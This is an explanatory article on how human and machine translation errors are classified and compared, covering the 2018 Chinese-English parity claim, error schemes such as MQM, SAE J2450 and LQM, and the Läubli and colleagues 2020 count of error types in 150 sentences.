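# Comparing human and machine translation errors by category

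## What counts as a translation error, and what would it mean for machines to match people?

A translation error is a place where a translation changes the meaning of the original or breaks the rules of the language it is written in. Researchers have counted the errors made by professional translators and by computer programs, mainly to find out whether machine translation has become as good as human translation. Such a count can show which side makes more errors, but it does not by itself show whether the two make different kinds. The difference matters in practice because someone checking a machine's draft needs to know where to look, and habits from checking colleagues' work may lead them to look in the wrong places.

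"Error" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, defines an error as a "violation of a rule of good writing or good translation according to specifications". Specifications are the written requirements for a particular job, so the same wording can be an error in one job and correct in another. MQM, or Multidimensional Quality Metrics, is a framework in which annotators mark each error in a translation and assign it a category and a severity. An early catalogue of its categories, *Multidimensional Quality Metric Quality Issue Types* (2013), from the translation quality research project QTLaunchPad, includes an example about Hungarian names. A text about Hungarian culture may explain that Hungarians put the family name first. A translator putting that text into Hungarian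 will leave out the explanation because any educated reader there already knows it, and the omission is not an error.

### Accuracy and fluency

Most schemes for classifying translation errors start from accuracy and fluency. Accuracy, sometimes called adequacy, is how faithfully the translation conveys the meaning of the source. Fluency is how well the translation reads in its own language, regardless of the source's meaning.

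The QTLaunchPad catalogue gives examples of both accuracy and fluency errors. In one, the source text warns against giving a medicine in doses greater than 200 mg, but the translation warns against doses less than 200 mg. The translation is fluent, since it is grammatical and easy to read, but it is inaccurate in a way that could kill someone. Another example is the sentence "The man was in seeing the his wife." If the original was about a man seeing his wife, the translation more or less keeps the meaning, but it isn't fluent English.

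To tell the two apart, QTLaunchPad adds the rule that a problem is never one of fluency if an annotator can detect it only by comparing the translation with the source. A reader who has only the translation can therefore catch bad grammar but not the reversed dose. The strongest systems still produce fluent mistranslations. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects texts that leading systems translate badly, including the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. The human translation uses a masculine noun, as the men's record requires.

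Accuracy and fluency errors are not always easy to tell apart. As Lommel, Burchardt and Popovic point out, a missing plural -s in an English noun phrase might be a grammar mistake, which is a fluency error, or it might mean the translator misread a plural noun as singular, which is an accuracy error. Some errors, called context errors, can be seen only by reading the surrounding text, such as when a name is translated in two different ways.

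Accuracy and fluency also trade off, at least among translations of a single sentence. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, give three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book." The version with *gab* ("gave") gets the full 25 points for fluency but 23 for accuracy, because "gave" is looser than "issued." The version with *stellte … aus* gets 25 for accuracy but 23 for fluency, because that past tense usually belongs to formal writing. The third version falls between them on both scales. Across a whole collection of sentences, the relationship reverses, and translations with high accuracy scores tend to have high fluency scores too. This reversal, the Simpson's paradox of the title, explains how some researchers could see a tradeoff while others thought the two scores nearly interchangeable.

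Literary translation shows a similar tension. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, scored 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels with automatic measures. The more a paragraph resembled text originally written in the target language, the less faithful it tended to be. This held for human translators and Google Translate, and more weakly for TranslateGemma, a translation model built on a large language model. Some of the difference between human and machine errors may therefore come from how each balances fluency against faithfulness, rather than from a difference in skill.

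### How machines produce a translation

Neural machine translation (NMT), the standard approach from about 2016 until recently, uses systems built only to translate. An encoder turns the source sentence into a series of numerical representations, and a decoder writes the translation one word at a time. At each step, the decoder computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words it has already written and a summary of the encoder's output, weighted toward the parts of the source that matter most at that step. Training adjusts the system to give a high probability to the translations in millions of sentence pairs, and does not treat accuracy and fluency as separate goals. Because each word depends on the ones already written, a wrong word early in the sentence can cause errors in the words after it. Most NMT systems also translated each sentence separately, so they could not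 use the previous sentence to help translate a pronoun or a name.

A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that can also translate. It too writes word by word, but it learned from text of all kinds, and the user asks for a translation in a prompt, which can include a whole document. Researchers now often ask for more than one attempt. For example, in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe the University of Amsterdam's entry for the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event at which teams run their systems on common test sets. They had an LLM produce a series of candidate translations for each passage, using a prompt that asked for refinement. LLM judges then compared the candidates in pairs, and the candidate with the most votes won.

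### The 2018 parity claim

Parity means that machine translation equals professional human translation. The best-known early claim of parity came from Microsoft. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) gave two definitions. Under the intuitive one, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human one. Under the statistical one, it reaches parity if people's quality scores for its translations of a test set do not differ significantly from their scores for human translations of the same set.

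Hassan and colleagues used the statistical definition, which anyone can check. But it defines parity as a failure to find a difference, so a small or noisy study will reach it more easily than a large and careful one. They made clear that parity in their sense does not mean that the machine is better or that its output is free of errors, and that a result on one test set does not carry over to other languages or subjects.

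Their system combined nine NMT models. Each model produced eight translations of a sentence, and a separate scoring step picked one. The test sentences were Chinese news from the WMT 2017 test set. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English candidate at a time, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. Three workers scored each item. The researchers deliberately damaged some of the English sentences and threw out the ratings of workers who failed to notice.

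The system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, a difference well within chance. On the statistical definition, that was parity.

| English version of the Chinese news | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best combined system | 69.0 |
| Professional translation, made from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output after human correction | 67.3 |
| Original human translation from WMT 2017 | 62.1 |
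| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The two human translations in the table are more than six points apart, over ten times the gap between the machine and the better human translation. Whether a machine matches "human translation" therefore depends heavily on which human translation is used. Hassan and colleagues commissioned the new one because they distrusted the old one, and they noticed that crowd workers who produce such translations often run the text through an online translator first.

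The scores of 69.0 and 68.5 also come from three rounds of rating on a single subset of the sentences, by nearly the same workers each time. On three other random subsets, the professional translation scored 0.7 to 2.1 points higher than the best system, but the difference was never statistically significant. That pattern could be due to chance, or the translator could be slightly better than the machine and the test too small to show it.

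The slider question asked only about meaning, so workers had no obvious reason to take points off a clumsy but faithful sentence. Critics later also objected that workers who see one sentence at a time cannot notice errors that depend on the rest of the article.

Hassan and colleagues also classified errors only in the machine translation. They took 500 of their best system's sentences and recorded which of nine types of error each one contained, with wrong words the most common. They had scored both the human and machine translations, but without the same breakdown for the human one, they could not tell whether people and machines make different kinds of errors. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) pointed out this omission in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, noting that whether the two sides' mistakes are "qualitatively different"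 remained an open question.

### Where the parity claim stands now

Machines now compare better with human translators on overall scores than they did in 2018. WMT's annotators mark errors in the human reference translation, the standard of comparison, just as they do in the machine output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined those annotations. In 2022 and 2023 the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it ranked first in none of the three, although the best system's lead was small, between 0.13 and 0.43 penalty points per segment (usually a sentence) on a scale where one minor error adds a point. Across all the campaigns, the share of human segments with at least one error ranged from 19% to 87%. This variation reflects differences in how the annotators worked as much as differences in translation quality.

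Quality scores can depend heavily on whether raters know what to look for, which is a reason for caution about the "layman human parity" that some researchers now speak of for languages with plenty of training data. Zouhar and colleagues had bilingual annotators rate translations of 317 difficult examples, first without help and then with a note of the specific failure to look for. Without the notes, the human translations averaged 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the systems that people rated, averaged 77.0. With the notes, the scores were 90.8 and 68.1. The gap does not describe ordinary use, because contributors chose examples that most systems fail on, and whoever wrote each human translation also wrote the notes.

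### Four senses of "qualitatively different"

Human and machine translations can differ in their error rate, their error mix, or both. The error rate is the number of errors of a given category per sentence or segment. The error mix is the share of a translation's errors that falls in each category. Suppose a person makes 10 errors in 100 sentences, 6 of accuracy and 4 of fluency, and a machine makes 30 errors, 18 of accuracy and 12 of fluency. The machine's error rate is three times the person's in both categories, but its error mix is the same, 60% accuracy and 40% fluency.

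"Qualitatively different" can mean a different mix of errors. Kim and colleagues give a real example from three WMT data sets, where annotators marked errors in names of people, places and organisations as a separate category. These made up 14.7% of human errors and 16.5% of machine errors from Hebrew into English, and 2.6% and 4.0% from English into Russian. From English into Spanish, the share was higher for the human reference, at 7.4% against 1.4% for the machines, though the human figure rests on only fifteen errors. A mix found in one language pair may not hold in another. Shares are also easy to misread because they must add up to 100%. If the machine in the made-up example stopped making fluency errors, the share of accuracy errors would rise from 60% to 100% without any new accuracy errors.

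People and machines could also differ in that only one of them makes a certain category of error. Annotators found words left in the source language, seemingly a machine-only error, in seven of the nine sets of human references that Kim and colleagues examined. This does not quite prove that people make the error unaided, because supposedly human translations often begin as machine output. In a small sample, a category that looks exclusive to one side may just be rare on the other.

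Human and machine errors could also differ in severity, the amount of harm they do, which annotators usually grade as minor, major or critical. Errors in the same category can vary in severity. When human translators got names wrong, the errors were major in 19% of cases from English into Russian and 38% from Hebrew into English. Two translations could have the same error rate and the same mix of categories while one contained all the most harmful errors, such as reversed doses. Matching people on severity may matter most to users, since Zouhar and colleagues suggest that one critical failure can be enough to break a reader's trust.

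Finally, the same label can cover different failures. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second human translation of the Chinese news, which included a final check by a native English speaker. One of its sentences, about meetings between Apple and managers of the retailer Suning, omitted the word "recently", and the researchers attributed such omissions to editing that favoured fluency over content. A machine that skips a word gets the same label, although no editor cut the word for fluency. The W3C glossary lists three attributes of an error: its type, its severity and its root cause. A count by category records only the type, so someone has to reread the sentences to find out whether two omissions have the same cause.

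## How are translation errors sorted, and where did the categories come from?

Researchers who built machine translation systems drew up lists of translation errors to find out which fault to work on next, while companies that bought translations drew up their own lists to decide fairly whether to accept a translator's work. Studies comparing people with machines have used both kinds of list, and some of those lists have no category for errors that people make fairly often.

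### Lists for finding faults in machines

In 2006 the leading systems were statistical, building sentences from short phrases whose translations they had learned from large collections of translated text. Developers tracked progress with automatic scores of how closely the output resembled a human translation. In *Error Analysis of Statistical Machine Translation Output*, Vilar, Xu and colleagues (2006) objected that developers cannot tell from such a score which problem is the biggest. They read their own system's output alongside human translations and sorted the errors by hand into five classes: missing words, word order, incorrect words, unknown words and punctuation. They left punctuation out of the analysis because it was a minor nuisance at the quality machines had reached.

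The subdivisions reflect what a developer might do about each error. A missing word is a "content word" if the sentence loses meaning without it, and a "filler word" if leaving it out harms only the grammar. Vilar and colleagues wanted developers to deal with missing content words first. They divided word-order errors by distance, since their system could often swap neighbouring words correctly but failed when words had to move further. Incorrect words included the wrong sense, the wrong form of the right word, extra words, poor style and idioms translated literally. Wrong forms made up about a third of the errors from English into Spanish, which has many more verb forms, but only a tenth in the other direction.

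For Chinese-to-English translation, Vilar and colleagues added to their list a class for named entities (proper names), divided into people, places, organisations and others. They added it because a system can usually copy an unfamiliar name from a European language into the English text, but has to convert a name written in Chinese characters, often by its sound.

Microsoft's 2018 parity study used nine categories based on this scheme. Hassan and colleagues kept missing words, incorrect words, word order and unknown words but dropped their subtypes. They also kept named entities and added events to the kinds of name covered. Their new categories were ungrammatical sentences, repeated words, collocations (words that habitually go together) and "factoids" (in language processing, usually things like numbers and dates). They did not explain the changes, but the old subtypes would have been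 little use, since fewer than 1% of their sentences had a word-order error and none had an unknown word.

Läubli and colleagues started from the nine categories when they compared that machine output with two human translations. They divided both incorrect words and missing words into "semantics" and "grammaticality". The machine made a semantic incorrect-word error, for instance, when it wrote that sweet potatoes had reached China by three main "lines", where a human translator wrote "channels". For missing words, the split restored the distinction between content and filler words that Hassan and colleagues had dropped. Läubli and colleagues removed "Ungrammatical" as a separate category, presumably because the new subtypes covered it, and grouped misspellings with unknown words. They also added a Context category for errors such as wrong pronouns or an unsuitable level of formality, because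 they were judging sentences within whole documents.

| Type of error | 2006 scheme | 2018 scheme | 2020 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words | Content words; filler words | Missing words | Semantics; grammaticality |
| Wrong words | Wrong sense; wrong form | Incorrect words | Semantics; grammaticality |
| Extra words | Under incorrect words | None | None |
| Style | Under incorrect words | None | None |
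| Idioms and set combinations | Idioms, under incorrect words | Collocation | Collocation |
| Repeated words | Under style | Word repetition | Word repetition |
| General bad grammar | No separate class | Ungrammatical | Under incorrect and missing words |
| Word order | Word or phrase; local or long-range | Word order | Word order |
| Names | Person, location, organisation, other (Chinese only) | The same, plus event | The same, plus event |
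| Numbers, dates and similar | None | Factoid | Factoid |
| Unknown words | Unknown stem; unseen form | Unknown words | Unknown words and misspellings |
| Punctuation | Listed but not counted | None | None |
| Visible only in context | None | None | Context |

The 2018 and 2020 schemes have no category for extra words. This gap matters little for a system that rarely adds any, but it matters when comparing machines with people, because human translators sometimes add words to make a sentence read better. In later counts with a fuller scheme, additions were one of the few categories in which people did worse than machines.

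Unlike in most later studies, annotators in the 2018 and 2020 studies also recorded only whether a sentence contained a given type of error. A sentence with three wrong words therefore counted once under incorrect words, rather than three times as it would if annotators marked each error. This method understates the gap between two translations when one has several errors of the same type in a sentence.

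### Checklists for judging translators

The other tradition began with companies that translated software and manuals in bulk. By the 1990s many of them were using spreadsheets in which a reviewer entered the number of errors of each type and got an overall score. The most widely used was the LISA QA Model, from the Localization Industry Standards Association, a trade body that closed in 2011. It had about twenty categories, covering layout and software problems as well as language, and three severity levels (minor, major and critical).

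The car industry had its own standard, J2450, which the engineering standards body SAE first released in 2001. According to SAE International's *J2450_201608 Translation Quality Metric* (2016), the standard covers service information such as repair instructions, whether a person or a machine translated it. It does not measure style, so SAE considers it unsuitable for owner's manuals and marketing texts.

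J2450 has seven categories: wrong term, syntactic error, omission or addition, word structure or agreement error, misspelling, punctuation error and miscellaneous error. Each has one weight for serious errors and another for minor ones. EC Innovations' *J2450*, a guide from a translation company, gives 5 points for a serious wrong term and 2 for a minor one, and 4 and 2 for syntactic errors. A high total means a poor translation. Giving the most points to wrong terms makes sense for a repair manual, where a mechanic has to know which part to remove.

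Companies often used these checklists for texts they were not designed for. Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit (2013), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, argued that no fixed list could suit every job, since jobs have different specifications. They also complained that human and machine translation were judged by unrelated methods, which made meaningful comparison impossible.

MQM was a catalogue from which users pick the categories they need. Its developers built it by comparing the error types in existing industry metrics and checking tools. They also looked at methods for evaluating machine translation, but these contributed very little because most did not name specific types of error. MQM's categories therefore come mainly from checks on human translators' work.

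By November 2013 the catalogue had 108 types in five branches: accuracy, fluency, design, internationalisation (how well a text or program is prepared for other languages) and verity. A verity error is a statement that is translated correctly but is untrue where the reader lives. For example, an American manual may describe a ground wire as bare copper, but German ground wires have green and yellow insulation. Lommel and colleagues expected most users to choose no more than twelve types, and offered a core set of 19. W3C's later list of MQM types has seven branches. Annotators can use a branch as a label when they do not need anything more specific.

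Lommel and colleagues also proposed a scoring formula. For any group of errors, the penalty is

penalty = (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) ÷ word count

Lommel and colleagues expressed the penalty as a percentage of the word count and subtracted it from 100. Two minor accuracy errors and one major one in a 500-word translation come to 7 points, or 1.4%, so with no other errors it scores 98.6. Translators could earn back points for fluency or verity problems in the source text, so one who improved on a badly written original could score above 100. The multipliers 1, 5 and 10 came from the LISA QA Model, and Lommel and colleagues said they did not know whether these were valid in general. A later version of MQM recommended 1, 10 and 100 instead.

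Researchers have adapted the catalogue to particular languages. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, compared three systems translating English into Croatian, where words must agree in gender, number, case and person. They gave each kind of agreement its own category, left out typography and added register. In one of their register examples, a Croatian version of "She was the first woman in space" translated "woman" with a slangy word closer to "broad".

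For English-to-Chinese translation, Ye and Toral (2020), in *Fine-grained Human Evaluation of Transformer and Recurrent Approaches to Neural Machine Translation*, removed the categories for spelling and word form, since Chinese has no alphabet and does not inflect its words. They added a category for classifiers, the small words that Chinese places between a number and a noun. Older systems had struggled with classifiers, but two of the three neural systems in the study made no classifier errors. Ye and Toral also kept the list fairly short, because annotators cannot hold too many categories in mind.

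### The version most research now builds on

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, produced the version of MQM that many later studies have followed. They worked at Google and needed a scheme for general texts, which professional translators could apply to the best systems and the human translations from WMT's 2020 test. Their annotators saw the whole document and chose from these categories:

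| Main category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency, character encoding |
| Terminology | Inappropriate for context, inconsistent use |
| Style | Awkward |
| Locale convention | Format of addresses, currency, dates, names, telephone numbers and times |
| Other | Any other issue |
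| Source error | A mistake in the original text (not scored) |
| Non-translation | A segment too garbled for the annotator to identify separate errors |

Terminology was part of accuracy in the 2013 version of MQM but is a main category in the 2021 scheme, so "accuracy errors" cover different sets of errors in the two. After a pilot run, Freitag and colleagues added a non-translation category for output too badly garbled to be broken down into separate errors.

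Annotators also graded each error as major, minor or neutral. A major error may mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but does not mislead. Neutral marks record an annotator's preferences and carry no penalty. Freitag and colleagues left out a "critical" grade because what counts as critical depends on the text's purpose, and they expected annotators to disagree. As a result, a reversed dose on a medicine label is penalized no more than any other major mistranslation.

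Each annotator's score for a segment is

score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

where "minor errors" leaves out the punctuation ones. A non-translation scores 25 on its own. Lower is better, and the final score is the average across annotators, of whom there were three per segment in this study. Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, so 25 is also the worst score that ordinary errors can add up to.

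Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by experiment. They fixed minor errors at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and repeatedly resampled the data to see whether the ranking of systems stayed the same. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. Minor punctuation errors got 0.1 because they rarely affect meaning and software can easily correct them. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", is a major error and gets the full 5.

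A sentence from the 2018 parity study can serve as an example. Läubli and colleagues quote a Chinese news story about a festival in Hong Kong. In the first sentence the machine called it the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival", and in the next it called the same event the "2016 Python Cultural Festival". The Chinese name is identical in both places. The second sentence also gives the dates as "12 to 14 July", although the Chinese mentions no month. Suppose that three annotators marked this part of the second sentence as follows (the marks are invented):

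| Annotator | Marks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Python", major mistranslation; "July", major addition | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Second | "Python", major mistranslation; "July", minor addition | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Third | "Python", major mistranslation; quotation marks, minor punctuation | 5 + 0.1 = 5.1 |

The segment's score is the average, about 7.0. The annotators agree about "Python", and nearly all the difference between their scores comes from "July", which one considers serious, another considers slight and a third misses.

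### What happens when two categories fit

A single wrong word can be a mistranslation, a terminology error and an awkward choice at once. The types in the 2006 scheme could overlap, and Vilar and colleagues noted that one error often causes another, as when a badly translated word also disrupts the word order. Industry checklists needed a firmer rule because a customer and a translator might argue over every point. In J2450, according to Milestone Localization's *Introduction to SAE J2450*, the evaluator picks the first suitable category in the list. When unsure about severity, the evaluator marks the error as serious.

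Freitag and colleagues had similar rules. If one stretch of text contained several errors, the annotator marked only the most severe. If the errors were equally severe, the annotator chose the category listed first, with accuracy before fluency and fluency before terminology.

The order of the list can change the result. In a translation with 100 equally severe errors, 40 might clearly be accuracy errors, 30 fluency errors, and 10 terminology errors, while the other 20 are wrong technical terms that also change the meaning.

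| Category | Accuracy listed first | Terminology listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 40 |
| Fluency | 30 | 30 |
| Terminology | 10 | 30 |

The 2021 scheme lists accuracy first and J2450 lists wrong terms first, so an error that fits both categories would be classified differently under each scheme. If people and machines made equal numbers of these errors, the choice of scheme would affect both equally. But if the machine made 20 and the human translator 5, the order of the list would decide whether the machine seemed to have a problem with accuracy or with terminology.

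The limit of five errors per segment also affects the mix of categories. If a segment contains four major mistranslations and three minor grammar errors, the annotator can mark all the mistranslations but only one of the grammar errors, which turns a ratio of four to three into four to one. Major errors in the 2021 data were mostly accuracy errors, so the limit probably removes more fluency errors than accuracy errors, most often in the worst translations. The non-translation label has an even larger effect because it replaces every other mark in a segment. If machines produce more garbled segments than people do, some of their errors never appear under accuracy or fluency.

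### Methods since 2021

Some evaluators have stopped using categories. Tom Kocmi and colleagues introduced Error Span Annotation (ESA) in 2024, and WMT adopted it for that year's evaluation. The annotator highlights each error, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first makes the annotator look closely before choosing a score. ESA is faster and cheaper than MQM and does not require annotators trained in a long list of categories, so it suits a campaign that mainly needs to rank systems. Its data can show that a human translation has fewer major errors than a machine's, but not whether those errors are omissions or bad grammar, unless someone goes back and labels them.

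The translation industry has kept its error categories. ISO 5060, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, covers how to evaluate human translation, raw machine translation and machine translation that a person has corrected. Evaluators give each error a type and a severity, then add up penalty points to get a score and a quality rating, much as with MQM. The standard is mainly for translation companies and their customers, who use it to agree on what to check.

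Another criticism of MQM is that its largest category, mistranslation, is too broad. In the 2021 data, mistranslation accounted for a third of all errors from English into German and 42% from Chinese into English. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) applied MQM to six large language models translating between English and seven Arabic dialects. Native speakers of each dialect marked 6,113 errors and labelled 60% of them mistranslations. The next largest category, addition, accounted for 7%.

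Magdy and colleagues concluded from the examples and from talking to the annotators that mistranslation had become a catch-all for idioms translated literally, missing politeness and answers in the wrong variety of Arabic. MQM has no obvious label for a reply in formal standard Arabic when the model was asked for Moroccan Arabic, even if every fact is right.

Their alternative, Linguistically Motivated Multidimensional Quality Metrics (LQM), sorts errors by the level of language at which the translation fails:

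| Level | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Sociolinguistics | Formal standard Arabic where the reader expects a dialect |
| Pragmatics | A proverb translated literally, or the wrong form of address |
| Semantics | A wrong name, an omission, or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person |
| Morphosyntax | A wrong verb tense or word order |
| Orthography | A misspelling or a wrong number format |
| Graphetics | Characters garbled by an encoding fault |

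Under LQM, the largest category was use of the standard language instead of the dialect (15% of marked errors), followed by wrong names and the wrong dialect (9% each). This breakdown is more useful to a developer than knowing that 60% of errors were mistranslations.

It is less clear how much LQM would help compare people with machines. Magdy and colleagues annotated only machine output, and they chose dialects because they expected problems there. A language with a narrower gap between its standard and spoken forms might produce a much smaller catch-all category. Their score uses the same kind of formula as the 2013 version of MQM, with weights of 1, 5 and 25 for minor, major and critical errors and a minimum of zero. One critical error therefore gives any translation of 25 words or fewer a score of zero.

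### One error in every scheme

Almost every scheme would give a different label to the error in the second sentence, where a festival became a "Python". The table shows the category that fits the error best under each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Label for "Python" |
|---|---|
| 2006 scheme, Chinese version | Named entity: other |
| 2018 and 2020 schemes | Named entity: event |
| LISA QA Model | Terminology |
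| SAE J2450 | Wrong term |
| MQM, 2013 | Accuracy: mistranslation or terminology |
| MQM for English into Chinese, 2020 | Accuracy: mistranslation of an entity |
| MQM for research, 2021 | Accuracy: mistranslation |
| ESA | No category, only a severity |
| ISO 5060 | Accuracy or terminology |
| LQM | Semantics: named entity |

None of these labels shows that the machine had translated the same name correctly one sentence earlier. Even the 2020 scheme would put the error under names, because its Context category is only for errors that do not clearly fit elsewhere. Läubli and colleagues acknowledged that some of the name errors they counted occurred because the system could not use context beyond the sentence. Counting only the Context category therefore underestimates the number of errors with this cause.

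"Python" is also wrong on its own, so a bilingual reader could catch it without seeing the first sentence. Suppose instead that the machine had written "Ullambana" and then "Yulan", the Chinese pronunciation of the name. Each would be acceptable alone, and only a reader of both sentences would notice a problem. In J2450 this would still be a wrong term, because EC Innovations' definition includes inconsistent translations of the same term. In the 2021 scheme it would be inconsistent use of terminology if the annotator regarded the festival's name as a term, and otherwise an inconsistency under fluency.

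## What did the first count of human and machine errors on the same sentences find?

Läubli and colleagues found more errors in the output of Microsoft's 2018 system than in either of two professional translations of the same Chinese news. The difference in the types of errors was less clear. One of the professional translations left out content more often than the machine did, and the two professional translations differed more from each other in their mix of error types than the machine's output differed from one of them.

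Their count filled the gap that Hassan and colleagues had left, although it was not strictly the first of its kind. Koponen's *Assessing Machine Translation Quality with Error Analysis* (2010) had already counted errors in published Finnish translations of three English texts and in the output of two early machine translation systems. Ahrenberg's *Comparing Machine Translation and Human Translation* (2017) studied two Swedish versions of a newspaper opinion article, one by a person and one by Google Translate. Ahrenberg counted the corrections that the machine version needed, 276 in 86 sentences, but did not count them for the human version.

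### The 150 sentences

Läubli and colleagues picked 150 sentences at random and compared three English translations of each:

- H_A is the professional translation that Microsoft commissioned for its 2018 study, with instructions not to use online translation tools.
- H_B is the translation that Läubli and colleagues ordered from a different agency, which had a native English speaker check the text afterwards.
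- MT_1 is the output of Microsoft's best system, the one behind the parity claim.

They ordered H_B only for articles first written in Chinese. Half of Microsoft's test set was English sentences translated into Chinese for the test, so none of those can be among the 150.

One of the researchers, a bilingual native speaker, labelled the types of error in each sentence of all three translations. The researcher saw each sentence inside its article, without being told which translation it came from. This blinding was probably imperfect, because someone who works on machine translation may have recognised the machine's sentences by their mistakes. With only one annotator, we also can't tell how many of the labels a second person would have accepted.

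The table gives the number of sentences, out of 150, that contained each type of error. "Significantly" means that chance alone would produce a difference this large at most one time in twenty.

| Type of error | H_A | H_B | MT_1 | Machine significantly worse than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect words | 51 | 52 | 85 | Both |
| – wrong meaning | 33 | 36 | 48 | Neither |
| – wrong grammar | 18 | 16 | 37 | Both |
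| Missing words | 37 | 69 | 56 | H_A only |
| – loss of meaning | 22 | 62 | 34 | Neither (significantly better than H_B) |
| – loss of grammar | 15 | 7 | 22 | H_B only |
| Names | 16 | 19 | 30 | H_A only |
| Collocation | 15 | 18 | 27 | Neither |
| Word order | 1 | 4 | 17 | Both |
| Context | 6 | 9 | 12 | Neither |
| Factoids | 1 | 1 | 6 | Neither |
| Word repetition | 2 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Unknown words and misspellings | 0 | 1 | 0 | Neither |
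| All marks | 129 | 177 | 237 | Both |
| Sentences with any error | 81 | 103 | 118 | H_A only |

The annotator found at least one error in 54% of the sentences in H_A and 69% in H_B, the two professional translations, and in 79% of those in the machine translation, MT_1. H_B had errors in 22 more sentences than H_A, a significant difference. MT_1 had errors in 15 more sentences than H_B, which could be due to chance, but it had significantly more error marks in total. Sentences with errors contained an average of two types of error in MT_1, 1.7 in H_B and 1.6 in H_A.

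### How well the published summary fits the counts

Läubli and colleagues concluded that the machine's output had "significantly more incorrect words, omissions, mistranslated names, and word order errors". All four claims hold against H_A, the human translation in Microsoft's data set, but only the claims about incorrect words and word order hold against H_B. On their data page, they limit the comparison to H_A, and with that limit the summary is accurate. A reader who sees only the paper's conclusion could easily take it as a finding about human translators in general.

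Word order is the clearest difference between the machine and both human translations. One of the Chinese sentences says that a company's plant in the old town of Qingdao stopped production at the end of the previous year. The machine wrote that the enterprise "is located in the old city of Qingdao plant" and then "at the end of last year to stop production". This includes the place, the date and the halt in production, but it is not grammatical. Läubli and colleagues found the result notable because earlier studies had reported that neural systems handled word order much better than statistical systems.

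H_A got this part of the sentence more or less right, saying that the company "stopped its production lines at the end of last year". H_B says the company "had a plant in Qingdao's old town but was shut down last year". This is much better English than the machine's version, but it drops the detail that the closure came at the end of the year, and a reader could think the whole company had closed.

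The machine made significantly more errors than the people in only one kind of incorrect word, those that were grammatically wrong, which appeared in 37 of its sentences against 18 and 16 of theirs. It also made more errors of meaning, in 48 sentences against 33 and 36, but these differences are not significant. Läubli and colleagues took the finding about incorrect words to mean that the machine was worse at choosing the right translation for individual words. They illustrated it with an error of meaning, from the sentence about sweet potatoes in which the machine wrote "lines" for "channels". A larger sample might well have shown a real difference in meaning too, but this one shows mainly that the machine had worse grammar.

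H_B's version of the sweet potato sentence reads naturally but makes a different claim from the original. According to the Chinese, the mainstream view is that the sweet potato arrived by three main routes. H_B begins "There are currently three theories" about its arrival.

As with missing words, the result for names depends on the translator. The machine and H_B each got a person's name wrong in 10 sentences, and H_A did so in one. Ten sentences may not mean ten separate misunderstandings, since a translator who misreads a name at the start of an article is likely to repeat the mistake throughout.

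### What people leave out

H_B left out meaningful words in 62 sentences, nearly three times as many as H_A and almost twice as many as the machine. Läubli and colleagues attributed this to the native speaker's final check. In the sentence about Apple and Suning, for example, H_B dropped the word "recently", which the other two versions kept. However, H_A described the meetings as being for "preparing enough resources", where the Chinese refers to a supply of goods. The machine translation has "adequate supply" and is arguably the best of the three.

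The editing may not be the whole explanation. Läubli and colleagues did not report a count for H_B before the check, so the translator could have made some of the cuts. Koponen found that omissions dominated human errors in ordinary published translations as well. That study looked at individual concepts in 69 English sentences from a European Commission paper, a software manual and a magazine article:

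| Errors in individual concepts | Human translations | Rule-based system | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 74 | 2 | 57 |
| Added | 34 | 1 | 24 |
| Mistranslated | 0 | 110 | 56 |
| Left in English | 3 | 8 | 26 |
| Total | 111 | 121 | 163 |

By these totals, the human translators did barely better than the rule-based system, which applied thousands of hand-written rules. But Koponen counted any concept that appeared in only one of the two versions of a sentence as an error, unless it was an acceptable substitute or clarification. Human translators often move information into a neighbouring sentence or leave it for the reader to infer, and this method counts both as omissions. The concepts that people added were all related to the original, whereas the statistical system put a "person" into a sentence about a place. The same error categories therefore cover different things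 for humans and machines, and many of the human "errors" were probably deliberate.

The annotator of the 150 news sentences had the whole article and could see when information had only been moved, so it is harder to attribute H_B's 62 sentences to moved information.

In the 2020 counts, H_B had as many error marks as the machine in the categories that mostly concern accuracy, but about a third as many in those that mostly concern fluency. The accuracy categories are words with the wrong meaning, missing content, names and factoids, which together come to 72 marks for H_A, 118 for H_B and 118 for the machine. The fluency categories are grammatically wrong or missing words and word order, which come to 34 for H_A, 27 for H_B and 76 for the machine.

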